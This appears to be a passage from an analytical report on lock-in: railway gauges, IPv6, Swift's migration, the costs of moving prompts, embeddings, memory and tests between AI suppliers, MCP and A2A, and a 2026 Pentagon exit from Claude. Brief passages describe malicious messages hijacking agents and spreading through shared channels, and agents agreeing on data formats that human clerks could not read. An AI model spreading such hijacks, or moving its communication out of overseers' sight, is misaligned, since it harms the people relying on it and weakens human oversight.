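IPv6 is the only one of the four without a fixed date, and it is also the furthest from completion. A date helps because each user can expect the others to move at the same time, which removes the doubt behind Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia. But users have to believe the date will be enforced, and an authority that depends on its users may not be able to enforce it. Swift could enforce its 2025 date because nearly everyone was ready and it could convert the remaining users' messages. Enforcing the address rule in 2026, however, would have meant rejecting large numbers of genuine payments.

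A central authority seems less important when each user benefits from switching alone, as with replacing the two-digit year, but somebody has to organise the switch when most of the benefit depends on others switching too. The Southern railways used a cartel, which would be hard to repeat because Congress banned traffic pools in 1887 and conspiracies in restraint of trade in 1890. A government or standards body could organise a switch lawfully and wouldn't need to fix prices.

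Four cases are too few to show which factor matters most, especially since they differ in so many other ways. They are also a biased sample, because people write more histories of dramatic escapes than of standards that everyone complained about but kept, though QWERTY is an exception.

### How an adapter can stall a change

Adapters make it easier to be the first to leave a standard. In the earlier example of ten agencies, an agency that left by itself lost money because it had to keep translating records for the other nine. If a cheap program did the translating, leaving by itself could become worthwhile.

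The same program can give the last agency a reason to stay. Suppose nine have moved, and the tenth would gain 10 million by following them at a cost of 4 million, for a net gain of 6 million. If it can instead keep its old system and buy a translator for 1 million that delivers 8 million of the benefit, it will net 7 million, so it stays. But if the translated records lack details that would have been worth 2 million to the other nine, the group as a whole is 1 million worse off than if the tenth had moved. The tenth doesn't bear the other agencies' loss, so it has no reason to take it into account. Charging it slightly more than 1 million to use the translator would make moving the better choice.

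Swift uses roughly this remedy. It still converts some MT payment instructions for banks that haven't finished switching to the new standard, but since January 2026 it has charged for this and says it may raise the price. Swift also marks each converted message so that the receiving bank can see who is still using the old format. Converted messages lack the structured data that makes the new standard useful.

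Other adapters have worked without such pressure, or have helped users switch by working badly. In 1878 the Erie Railroad finished laying a third rail along its main line in New York, so that trains built for either track width could use it. More than 20 companies with branch lines could then convert when it suited them, and old locomotives that couldn't be converted ran until they wore out. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried cars with adjustable wheels, but they worked badly, and within a few years it converted its track. In the South, steam hoists were expensive enough that the railways kept looking for something better.

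NAT is closer to the tenth agency's translator. It works so well that many network operators can put off IPv6 for years, and each one that does gives the others a reason to keep IPv4 running. Windowing similarly postponed part of the year 2000 problem. A rule that reads the two-digit year 19 as 2019 may still read 20 as 1920, and Martyn Thomas recalls speculation about what would happen when such windows ended.

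This complicates Marro and Torr's hope that AI will weaken lock-in by making adapters cheap to build. Such adapters could also let a council put off replacing a bad schema indefinitely, because an AI system can convert whatever arrives into the 300 fields. A claimant might even be able to hand in a paper letter and have it accepted, although the office still couldn't process it without AI.

### Leaving a standard is not the same as leaving the technology

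All of these users switched from one standard to another. The railways kept running trains, and the banks kept sending electronic messages. By 1881, about 95% of track outside the South already had the standard gauge or one compatible with it, so a converted line immediately joined a larger network. A benefits office that returned to paper would be joining a smaller network, with fewer trained clerks and fewer banks and landlords willing to deal with paper.

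The costs also differ. Moving the rails was a one-time expense that saved money every year afterward. Returning work from AI to people would probably add a yearly cost, mostly in salaries. Suppose each of the ten agencies would spend 4 million to change back and then an extra 0.5 million a year, which has a present value of 10 million at the earlier discount rate. Each agency would end up 14 million worse off, even if all ten changed back on the same day. A cartel or a deadline can solve a coordination problem, but here the agencies would lose money even if they coordinated. For them to change back, someone would have to value what the accounts leave out, such as a clerk's discretion, enough to pay for it or require it by law.

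The bank payments change even went in the opposite direction, from a format with free text that staff often had to interpret to one with fixed fields that software can process alone. Swift offers a free AI tool to help banks and their customers sort old addresses into those fields.

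## How do interfaces tie an organisation to one AI system?

Banks and railways found it hard to abandon their old standards individually because they had to connect with one another. An organisation's ties to its AI supplier mostly don't involve other organisations. When the benefits office changes supplier, no other office has to switch, but the benefits office must redo whatever it has fitted to the old model. Suppose the office's agent runs on a model that one company hosts, and the office wants to switch to a rival's model. The office's ties to its current supplier fall into seven layers.

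| Layer | What it is in the benefits office | What the office must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | The form in which its software sends text to the model and gets answers | The connecting code |
| Tool-calling schema | Descriptions of the databases and programs the agent may use | The same descriptions in the new supplier's format |
| Prompts | Written instructions, adjusted over time to one model's habits | Any instructions that now fail |
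| Embeddings | Lists of numbers by which one model represents the text of old case files | All of the lists |
| Fine-tuned weights | A model trained further on the office's own decisions | The training |
| Agent memory | The agent's notes on earlier cases | The export and conversion of the notes |
| Tests and approvals | Evidence that this model handles claims properly | Most of the evidence |

The first two layers usually do little to tie an organisation to one supplier. Suppliers' APIs take much the same inputs, such as the name of a model, a list of messages and a few settings. Tool calling, which lets a model request a database search or a calculation, also works similarly across suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both define each tool by a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs, though they label the schema differently. A short adapter can convert one format into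 the other, and some adapters are free.

These ties grow stronger when a supplier adds features that its rivals lack. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of the companies involved in supplying AI, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that a model provider can lock developers in by bundling its model with programming tools and special features. They also argue that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant". They don't measure that cost, but experiments on the other layers give some idea of it.

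### Do prompts still work on another model?

People who write prompts for a product revise them whenever the output is wrong. After a year or two, a prompt may contain dozens of small corrections for errors typical of one model.

In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe how this affected Tursio, their company's search product, which turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. They built it in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. Each question triggers an average of 33 model calls. OpenAI then gave a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32k. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would retire that model too.

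The old prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on the original model, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Both newer models sometimes invented database columns, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes gave answers in a format that Tursio's software couldn't read. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the original model had inferred. After the team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and more examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test. All three models came from OpenAI, so an organisation can face this work even if it keeps the same supplier.

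If the benefits office decided 10,000 claims a month, even a 2% failure rate after a move to another AI system would mean 200 faulty decisions a month. The office wouldn't know which decisions were faulty without checking.

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, switched model suppliers for a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month. When its model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, neared retirement, the team tried the existing prompt on 11 other models. They rejected two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the XML structure that the product's software requires. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same fault until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

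Six of the 11 models clearly gave more correct answers than the old one on both test sets. The team then tried to improve the prompt for one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the old prompt. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite where the system has to process files. The old prompt worked well with the replacements, but they were also newer models, and a better model can give more correct answers even when the prompt suits it poorly.

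Researchers have also tested prompts that a program had optimised for one model, where the fit should be closest. The results are mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference. On average, another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the receiving model's ordinary performance.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles between models. Results improved in 31 of 49 pairings, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two.
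- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks. They usually helped Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the unoptimised prompt.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked on one model. Shortened prompts from one small Google model kept 96.7% of their accuracy on five others, but portability varied sharply with the model that had produced the prompt.

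*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier research that found the best prompt templates don't transfer even within one family of models. This is compatible with Verint's experience, because a prompt that is no longer the best can still be good enough. An organisation that needs only adequate results can probably keep most of its prompts, but it has to test them to find out which ones.

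### What happens to the embeddings?

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search old case files, the office's system converts a question into an embedding and finds the stored embeddings closest to it. The question and the files must normally go through the same model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings from five models directly. In 14 of 20 pairings, one model's embedding of a text was almost never closest to the other model's embedding of the same text. In the other six, all among three models built on the same base, it almost always was.

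The simplest remedy is to embed everything again. Suppose a national benefits ministry has 200 million documents of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 200 billion tokens. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* costs $0.02 per million tokens, so the job would cost $4,000. OpenAI's larger model costs $0.13 per million, which would bring the total to $26,000. *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* lists Google's price as $0.15 per million, for a total of $30,000. At 10 million tokens a minute, the highest limit OpenAI lists for the small model, the job would take about two weeks.

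Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, tried to avoid re-embedding the whole collection by training a small adapter to turn a new model's embedding of a question into one that fits the old collection. The training used 20,000 of the collection's million documents, embedded by both models. On three sets of texts, searches through the adapter found 95–99% of what a complete re-embedding would have found, compared with 59–72% without the adapter. When the old model was a much older and simpler type, the best adapter reached only 71.5%.

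Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model, since an organisation that keeps its old embeddings could also keep that model, if it is still available. An adapter is therefore useful only if it beats the old model. They tested 27 pairs of models on collections of passages, code and encyclopedia text. In one typical pair, the old model placed 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one 88.1%, so an adapter had to reach about 95% of the new model's score to match the old model. A simple adapter reached 47% of the new model's score, and the best of five types reached 64%. Adapters beat the old model in only one pair, where both models came from the same family, and the margin was negligible.

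The two studies differ partly because they scored searches differently. Vejendla used documents as the questions and counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it. Zhao and colleagues counted documents that had been judged relevant to the question, which is closer to what a caseworker needs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a more gradual method, in which the old collection proposes candidates for each search and the new model embeds and re-ranks only those. If each search brings up *k* candidates from *N* documents, the expected share of documents re-embedded after *m* searches is at most

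1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

With 50 candidates per search, the ministry would have re-embedded at most about 22% of its 200 million documents after a million searches. In the typical pair above, this method came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's results after re-embedding 26% of the collection. The ministry must still embed every remaining document before it can retire the old collection, so the method only postpones the cost. At current prices, postponing a $4,000 bill hardly seems worth the trouble, though the method could help a ministry that can't wait two weeks for better searches.

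Re-embedding also requires the original texts. Jha and colleagues developed a way to translate embeddings without the texts or the old model, mainly to show what a thief could learn from a stolen collection. On text similar to the method's training material, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any other of 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases. On medical records, the rate fell to 1% for one pair of models. A ministry that wants to be able to switch systems should keep its documents and not rely on translating its embeddings later.

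### Fine-tuned weights and stored memory

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further on chosen examples. When a supplier hosts the model, the customer usually can't take the new weights elsewhere. If the model is open, the customer can keep running its fine-tuned version, but the changes work only in that model. The training examples are easy to move to another model, provided the customer kept them and has the right to reuse them.

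Early signs suggest that some of the training itself could move to another system. *Don't Start Over* (2026) transferred prompts personalised to individual users through a chain of five models from different developers without retraining them on the users' original data. Performance dipped only slightly.

An agent's memory may be harder to move, because the supplier may hold the only complete record. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes relationships in which a person can't reconstruct the history without the AI's help. In one example, a customer contests a decision and the company cites archived conversations that the customer has no copy of. The paper is theoretical and concerns consumers, but the benefits office could be in the same position. If its agent has three years of notes on which landlords send unreliable documents, and no clerk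 has a copy, the office loses that knowledge when it leaves the supplier.

Even if an agent is exported in full, it may behave differently on a new model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved an agent's saved state among three models and measured its compliance under pressure. The compliance rate shifted by 3.3 percentage points between one pair of models and 2.5 points between another, with no significant change between the third pair. These shifts are small, but they give a benefits office another reason to test the agent again after switching models.

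### Why testing costs more than computing

Suppose the ministry uses its AI system in 300 workflows, such as checking a tenancy agreement or calculating an overpayment. If testing each one on a new model takes 40 hours, testing them all would take 12,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of work for one person. At $50 an hour it would cost $600,000, which is 20 times the most expensive re-embedding above and 150 times the cheapest. The 300 workflows and 40 hours are invented, but testing 300 workflows would still cost more than the $30,000 re-embedding if each took more than two hours.

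Verint's experience shows how to reduce this work. Three people judged 146 answers by hand, and the team used their judgments to measure how often automatic graders were wrong. The best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers on the company's own test set, but also 38% of the incorrect ones. Casey and colleagues corrected for these errors statistically and reported a range for each model's accuracy. The team doesn't have to repeat the human judgments for the next model, so later moves should take less work. Tursio similarly drew up 110 test questions from real use, which it can run whenever a new model appears.

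But the automatic grader was itself a language model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Verint can now change its main model more easily, partly because this second model checks the results. When Anthropic retires Claude 4 Sonnet, the team will have to measure its replacement's errors too.

Approvals are harder to automate, and cheaper computing doesn't make them faster. Verint considered only models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in the regions it serves. These checks ruled out many models before anyone tested their answers. A public body might also need legal advice, a security review and the consent of a works council.

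Some of this cost is unavoidable even for an organisation that stays with its supplier. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has had to replace retired models roughly every 12 months. If the ministry must spend most of the $600,000 just to move to its supplier's next model, only the extra cost of choosing a rival is a cost of leaving. Forced upgrades therefore weaken supplier lock-in when they happen, but they also mean that an organisation relying on AI has to keep paying for tests every year.

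### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Two open standards now cover parts of the connection between agents and everything around them. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications with tools and data. It works roughly like this:

1. The office puts a small program, called a server, in front of each of its systems, such as the rent register.
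2. The agent's software connects to the server and asks what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, with a description and an input schema for each.
3. The software passes the list to the model along with the claim. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the software sends that request to the server.
4. The server carries out the request, and the software adds the result to the text that the model is working from.

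An office with 12 internal systems and three AI suppliers might need 36 separate connections without the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With MCP, it needs 12 servers, one for each system, and three clients, which are the matching programs on the AI side. A fourth supplier would add only one more client.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. A claimant's agent could read the card of the office's agent, send it a task, answer its questions and receive a decision, without either side revealing which model it uses. The messages travel over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

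Neither company now controls its standard alone. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to a new body under the same foundation that December. By then, OpenAI and Google had adopted MCP, although a competitor wrote it. The American and Indian government services that let agents query official documents and statistics also use it. MCP's software kits had tens of millions of downloads a month by the end of 2025, but automated systems make many of these, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations depend on the protocol.

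MCP mainly standardises the second layer in the table, and A2A adds a common way for agents to exchange tasks. They don't change the prompts, embeddings, weights, tests or approvals. MCP's tool descriptions are also a kind of prompt, so a description that works with one model may mislead another. Neither protocol specifies what the data means. For example, two councils can both offer a tool that returns "household income", one before tax and the other after.

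### Could the protocol itself become the trap?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that a common protocol for agents may be hard to leave if it turns out to be insecure or harmful, because an organisation that moved away alone could lose valuable traffic. This is the same problem the ten agencies faced, but it now comes from a standard that was meant to reduce their dependence.

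One example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's networks use to share which addresses they can reach. The original protocol has no way to verify these announcements, so any network can announce a route to any other, even if it has none. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of BGP exists, but network operators have been slow to adopt it.

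A faulty agent protocol could be worse in one respect, because agents act on what they receive. Chan and colleagues mention malicious messages that take over one agent and spread to others through shared channels. They also expect some companies to shape protocols in their own interest, for example by making it hard for agents to block advertising.

Agents may be more flexible than internet routers, though. In one scheme that Chan and colleagues describe, two agents agree in ordinary language on a more efficient data format and then switch to it. If this worked reliably, changing a protocol might not require a long campaign by a standards body. But the formats could then change faster than outsiders could follow, and a clerk who had to step in might not be able to read the messages.

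### Interchangeable suppliers and dependence on AI

A protocol that makes AI suppliers interchangeable could still deepen dependence on AI in general, because it weakens one reason to keep people trained. Suppose the benefits office can keep a few clerks as a backup for 150,000 a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that its AI supplier will fail or become unaffordable, and rebuilding everything for a rival would then cost 2 million. If the clerks could prevent that loss, they would save an expected 200,000 a year, so the office should keep them. But if common protocols and reusable tests cut the cost of changing supplier to 200,000, the clerks would save only 20,000 a year, and a sensible manager would let them go because they cost more than they save.

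The clerks are worth more if all the suppliers can fail together, perhaps because of a court order or a flaw in the shared protocol. If such a failure would cost the office 10 million, a 1% chance of it each year adds 100,000 to the clerks' value, which still isn't enough to justify keeping them, but a 2% chance adds 200,000, which is. Nobody has good figures for a failure of this kind, and much of the cost would fall on claimants rather than the council's budget, so managers will probably underestimate it.

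Easier connections should also lead to more use of AI. Chan and colleagues hope for this, and compare agent protocols with HTTPS, the secure web protocol that made online shopping practical. As agents take over more work, they may also change the records that people would need to take it back. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, which is about software development, contrasts the lasting documents that people used to approve with the plans, notes and drafts that AI agents generate and often overwrite. If agents maintain the office's connections this way, the office could change supplier every year and still have fewer and fewer employees who know how its systems fit together.

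There are good objections to this argument. An MCP server doesn't exclude people, since a programmer could use its tool descriptions and schemas to build a screen for clerks, or let rule-based software send the same requests. An office might keep its clerks for reasons unrelated to supplier failure, such as a legal duty or claimants who want to talk to someone, and a common protocol wouldn't change those reasons. It might also have dismissed them without any protocol, to save money. None of the studies above measured whether organisations that can change AI supplier easily keep fewer people able to do the work, so the effect is plausible but untested.

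## How hard has it been to leave an AI supplier in practice?

The US Department of Defense spent about seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from its systems. Organisations usually change software suppliers in private, but this time officials, contractors and staff talked to reporters throughout. Many spoke anonymously and few gave figures, so the case is better evidence of how long leaving took than of what it cost.

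Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only model on those networks in February 2026, although staff could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems. The military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis and targeting platform made by the software company Palantir.

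The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department had six months to phase Claude out. Emil Michael, the department's lead negotiator, recalled in Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders had been alarmed to find themselves so dependent on one company "without another alternative".

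### What people expected

Early forecasts were pessimistic. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported on 4 March that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software, and Reuters could not find out how long that would take. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the department had.

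A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. The rest of the switch was slower, because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately and any replacement had to pass a security review before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes "months and months and months".

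### How the deadline moved

Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the date to 2 September. Her memo, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days on 2 April, moving the date to 29 September.

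The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. By then, more than a quarter of the 180 days had passed.

Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Anthropic. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, asking them to report every use of Claude by 1 August and remove it by 1 September.

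Air Force Times reported that some staff were deliberately "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and leaving in a way that would let them return.

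This wasn't unreasonable, because Anthropic was suing and a court might have reversed the ban. A federal appeals court did not uphold the ban until 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Banks had a similar reason to put off preparing for Swift's new address rule if they doubted Swift would enforce it.

### Where the work went

Most of the work seems to have gone to other AI systems. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but moving the work took longer. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven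 AI companies for its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that from the start of March the department had 25 heavy AI users from five regional commands try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and changing the prompts for each model improved the results, much as Tursio found when it moved between OpenAI's models. Some testers had expected to prefer Claude, but a senior official said they objected less than the department had feared. The official would not share scores.

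One official told Air Force Times that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a job they had previously given to Claude. Developers also faced losing agents they had built to sift through data. Nobody said how many tasks this affected or how long the manual work lasted.

### Conflicting accounts of the result

On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The exit therefore took about 220 days, nearly 40 more than the original six months, and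 ended about a week after the final deadline.

The accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting). According to BBC News Mundo, Maven was the system through which the department used Claude to analyse intelligence.

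Both accounts could be partly right. The services may have stopped using Claude at different times, since a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the Corps would not use it in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael may also have counted Maven as moved once other models were running in it, even if some users had not switched. Settling the question would take usage records.

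People also disagreed about how the change affected the work. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in mid-October that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said on CBS that the change had not hindered operations. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But early in the phase-out, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

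One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, had no API, did not let users build agents and could not connect to their email. The choice of model therefore probably explains only part of the twelvefold difference, and someone using ChatGPT at home might have noticed a similar gap.

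Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Michael had led the failed negotiations, Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and some of the unhappy staff had built their work around Claude. Sankar and the staff could both be right, since operations can stay on schedule while analysts work longer hours.

Michael's 90% figure also doesn't measure mistakes. Scientific American pointed out that people who use one model for months learn which of its answers need checking. After a change, they may keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the new model makes different ones. Kahn worried that staff would be slightly more likely to trust the machine too much in the early stages, but nobody has reported whether this led to bad decisions.

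### How far the case applies elsewhere

The department took longer to leave than its leaders had ordered, but far less time than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. That comparison makes the department look slightly faster than it was, because Saunders meant the time needed to certify a replacement system, and an organisation can remove a model without replacing everything it did. A former defence official told the BBC that tools like Claude are not "plug and play" and are painful to remove, though in this case the difficulty lasted months rather than years.

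Few organisations would have as much help leaving a supplier as the department had. Three rival models were already running on its unclassified systems, and nine weeks after the order, seven companies had agreements for the classified ones. The order came from the president and the defence secretary, and one official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A council's IT manager who wanted a cheaper supplier could not count on the same compliance.

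The way the department used Claude probably helped too. Kahn describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting by itself. If so, most of the data formats underneath could stay as they were. The department also kept Maven and changed only the model inside it. Nobody ordered the department to leave Palantir, which supplies the platform, and doing that might be much harder.

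In other ways the department had a harder time than most organisations would, because it was changing models during a military conflict and on networks with unusually strict security rules. Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies were dropping Claude within about a week of the order, while the military was still using it in Iran.

The case shows very little about dependence on AI in general, because the department never tried to stop using AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Michael's remedy for relying on one model was to use several. The searches in Excel are the only sign that staff went back to working without AI, and Claude had by then been on classified networks for less than two years. Staff presumably still remembered how to do the work themselves, which might not be true after ten years.

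### Could AI agents do the moving?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI agents will soon make leaving a supplier very cheap. According to the paper, users stay with systems of record, such as bank accounts, payroll systems and customer databases, largely because leaving means moving old records, updating regular payments, continuing to meet legal requirements and notifying everyone affected. Agents should be able to do these tasks because they have clear tests of success, such as whether the data moved or the payment went through. They could match the old schema to the new one, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one was stable. As agents get cheaper, the cost of switching would fall towards zero.

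The paper predicts that two kinds of lock-in will survive. The first comes from data that a customer cannot export, such as the interaction history a supplier uses to train a better model. The second comes from other organisations' refusal to move. That refusal might matter less because an agent can keep its user active on both the old and new networks, so users would not all have to leave together.

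This argument applies to some of the Pentagon's work, because agents could have searched contractors' software for calls to Claude and rebuilt many of the workflows in Maven. But they could not have approved a model for a classified network or made the Air Force issue a one-page order sooner.

The paper's own theory helps to explain the difference. It separates the cost of doing a task from the cost of checking it, and expects the cost of checking to fall much more slowly because it depends on human time. In simplified notation, the cost of checking is

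*c* = *w* × *t*/*S*

Here *w* is the wage of the expert who checks the work, *t* is the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's level of experience. An agent might move a payroll system in a day, but *t* could be many months if nobody notices a wrong tax code until the end of the tax year.

Suppose switching suppliers used to cost 1 million, with 700,000 for converting data and software and 300,000 for checks and approvals. If agents cut the conversion cost by 95%, the total falls to 335,000. That saves the customer about two-thirds, which could easily decide whether it leaves. But even if conversion then became free, the customer would save only another 35,000.

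The paper later accepts that some systems of record will stay hard to leave because mistakes would be so costly. Its example is a payroll provider, which is responsible for filing taxes and correcting errors. The paper also argues that established companies can check work more cheaply because they have years of resolved errors and disputes to compare it with. This looks like a third kind of lock-in, and it fits the Pentagon's security reviews better than the other two.

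The paper offers no data from completed migrations, so its claim that switching costs will fall is still a prediction. A fair test would compare an estimate made before a move with the full cost afterward, including the cost of checking the work and fixing errors found later. The Pentagon's exit doesn't allow that comparison, because officials didn't give its total cost or say how much of the rebuilding AI did.

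Suppliers may also try to keep the agents out. The paper predicts that platforms will limit how many requests an agent can make, ban agents in their terms of service, and eventually demand proof that a human is present. An agent can log in and take the customer's data if the law treats it as the customer. If the law treats it as automated traffic, the supplier can refuse it access, and the customer may have to move the records by hand.

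## How can a format shut people out of the work?

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, some of its staff went back to searching datasets in Excel. They could do that because people could still open and understand the data. An organisation that has rebuilt its records and procedures around AI agents may not have this option.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* compares software for people with software for agents. Its main contrasts are these:

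| | For people | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| How the user reaches it | Screens and menus | API or tool call |
| Input | Flexible, often ambiguous | Structured and checked |
| Who carries out the steps | A person | The agent, unaided |
| Order of the steps | Fixed in advance | Chosen each time |
| Main design goal | Ease of use | Reliability |

Work is harder for a person to take over when its steps have no fixed order. In an ordinary office, every claim goes through the same stages, so a clerk who takes over a half-finished one knows what comes next. If an agent chooses the stages for each claim, the clerk first has to work out what it has already done. The paper predicts that screens for people will survive mostly for "supervision, debugging, and exception handling". People could then watch the work and handle unusual cases, but might have no screen for processing an ordinary one.

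The paper is a conceptual argument without data, and it accepts that many systems will have to serve people and agents at once. Some of its advice, such as naming operations clearly and writing down how they can fail, would help clerks too. A format would have to do something more specific to shut people out, and there are at least five ways this could happen.

### Five ways to lose the human route

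One way a format can shut people out is by storing records they can't read. Suppose a benefits office's schema stores each family's living arrangements as a code, such as HC-17 for a grandparent who stays on weekdays. Software can look the code up instantly, but a clerk needs the manual, which nobody has updated since the clerks stopped using it. The code also leaves out details the paper form showed, such as an answer that made it obvious the claimant had misunderstood the question.

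Volume and speed can exclude people even when every record is clear. An agent that can file with almost no effort may report each change in a claimant's weekly pay and appeal every refusal. Other organisations also come to expect quick answers. If a bank's software cancels a request after ten seconds, no clerk will answer in time.

The office may also close its counter, telephone line or paper route, which will probably seem sensible. A counter that costs 200,000 a year and gets 10,000 visits costs 20 per visit. If visits fall to 500, each costs 400, and a manager will struggle to justify keeping the counter open. But the people who still come may well be those whose cases fit the 300 fields worst.

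Institutions usually lose trained staff more gradually, as retirees aren't replaced and the people who remain get less practice. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck. Once human capacity falls below some threshold, the money needed to rebuild it seems to do more good elsewhere, so a rational institution never rebuilds it. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below that threshold within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. The paper is speculative, and the simulation isn't evidence about any real institution. Sahoo also attributes the loss to competition for attention and budgets, not to formats.

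Even an office that kept its clerks, counter and paper forms could be unable to do its work by hand if its partners accepted only machine submissions. This already happens without AI. US companies must send their financial statements to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, in a machine-readable format, as the commission's *Inline XBRL* explains. A company that submitted typed accounts on paper instead would break the rules, however good its accountants were.

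### How much of the blame belongs to the format?

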